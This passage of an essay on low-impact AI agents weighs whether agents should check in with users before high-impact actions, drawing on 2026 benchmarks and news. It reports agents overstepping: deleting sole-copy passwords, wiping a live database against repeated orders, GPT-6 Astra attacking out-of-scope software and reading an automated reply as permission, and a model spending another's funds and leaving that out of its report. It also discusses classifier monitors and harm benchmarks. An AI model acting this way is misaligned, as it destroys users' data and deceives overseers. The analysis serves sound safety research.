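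Having an agent ask its user about high-impact actions, instead of penalizing it for them, would avoid much of the usefulness problem, because the agent could still do something big if the user agreed. *Calibrating Conservatism* already allows deferring to someone else as the safe default, so designers have a starting point.

Turner's immediate second thought was that people might simply ask a language model to check with them, and it would. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

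The best evidence in its favour comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied what agents do beyond a harmless request. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and another is the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four coding products tested deleted the passwords. In paired tests, Claude Code overstepped 17.1% of the time when the instructions didn't spell out what it had permission to do, and never when they did.

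The software around a model matters even more. OpenHands, a coding tool that stops and asks before continuing, overstepped 0.2% to 4.5% of the time, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. A designer can therefore prevent many unrequested actions without measuring impact.

Spelling out the permitted scope works only if the user thinks of everything that matters, and low-impact agents were meant for cases where nobody can. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on instructions that left the operation, its object or its scope unstated. According to Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, the agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Warning them about the possible consequences didn't make them significantly less likely to go ahead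 when the target was unclear. This suggests that merely giving an agent an impact score may not be enough, and that the score should trigger a pause the agent can't skip.

Clear instructions can fail too. According to @IT, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database with more than 1,200 records after a user had told it 11 times not to change anything. AISI tested whether three OpenAI models would carry out a simulated attack on out-of-scope software. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the oldest, GPT-5.5, never completed one, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 29.2%. Astra still attacked out-of-scope software occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say exactly what was in scope.

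Astra often asked for permission, while the two older models never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is therefore not enough, because an agent inclined to continue can interpret a vague answer as a yes.

These results have limits because AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. OpenAI's own tests also gave very different results. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. A model can evidently look safe in one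 test and unsafe in another, which is a reason not to rely on instructions alone.

### Impact is not permission

A trigger based on impact would still miss some of these cases. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a model that needed test currency with no monetary value and spent somebody else's. It reasoned that the funds were effectively abandoned, and left their source out of its final report. OpenAI concluded that a model can replace the owner's permission with its own judgement about likely harm. An impact measure could easily have the same flaw, because spending worthless tokens hardly changes what anyone can do.

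An agent should also sometimes ask the user before doing something it has permission to do. Mint reports that a reviewer let Meta's Muse agent act without asking each time, and the agent accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. He had expected it to check with him about offers.

*SEAM* (2026) tests a third kind of case, in which the danger is visible only to someone who combines two harmless facts. It uses 150 rules about everyday hazards, such as allergies and medicines that interact. For example, an agent might order a meal containing nuts when another page lists the guest's nut allergy. According to the paper's subtitle, agents "know the harm between screens, and commit it anyway". Ordering a meal is a small action by nearly any value-agnostic measure, so AUP with random goals probably wouldn't flag it.

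Impact scores could be more useful for deciding which unrequested actions an agent should ask about first. *SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios designed to tempt coding agents into overstepping, found that they overstepped in about one in five harmless tasks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. Most users would want an agent to ask before deleting a database, but not before creating every spare script. Turner's idea is most promising here, because deleting a database affects what people can do later far more than creating a spare script does.

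However, it has a strong competitor in Claude Code's "auto" mode, which uses a classifier to check each action for dangers such as mass deletion and leaks of confidential data. Auto mode blocks risky actions and tells the agent to try something else, and it asks the user only if the agent persists. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people stopped 13.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is very large.

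Given the same figures, asking people shouldn't be the only response to a warning. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and a trigger catches 89% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The user gets about 109 questions, and only 9 concern real dangers. If the user stops 13.6% of those 9, the system prevents about one dangerous action. Asking fewer questions would help only a little, because testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous actions even at the start of a session. The system probably needs to block the action first, as auto mode does, or explain clearly what the user could lose.

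Researchers now have better ways to test this than they did in 2020. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) introduced a method for searching for ordinary instructions that lead computer-using agents to cause serious harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) builds on that work by pairing each task's usual success test with a second program that checks for harm. An agent can't pass both by doing nothing, so using them together would reveal an impact penalty that makes an agent safe only by making it useless.

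Turner's check-in idea would have convincing support if an AUP trigger caught dangers that an ordinary classifier misses, especially kinds nobody had listed, without making agents ask more questions. The agents would also have to wait for a real answer and complete about as many tasks as before. If a classifier or a plain instruction does just as well, Turner's second thought was right and designers don't need an impact measure for check-ins.
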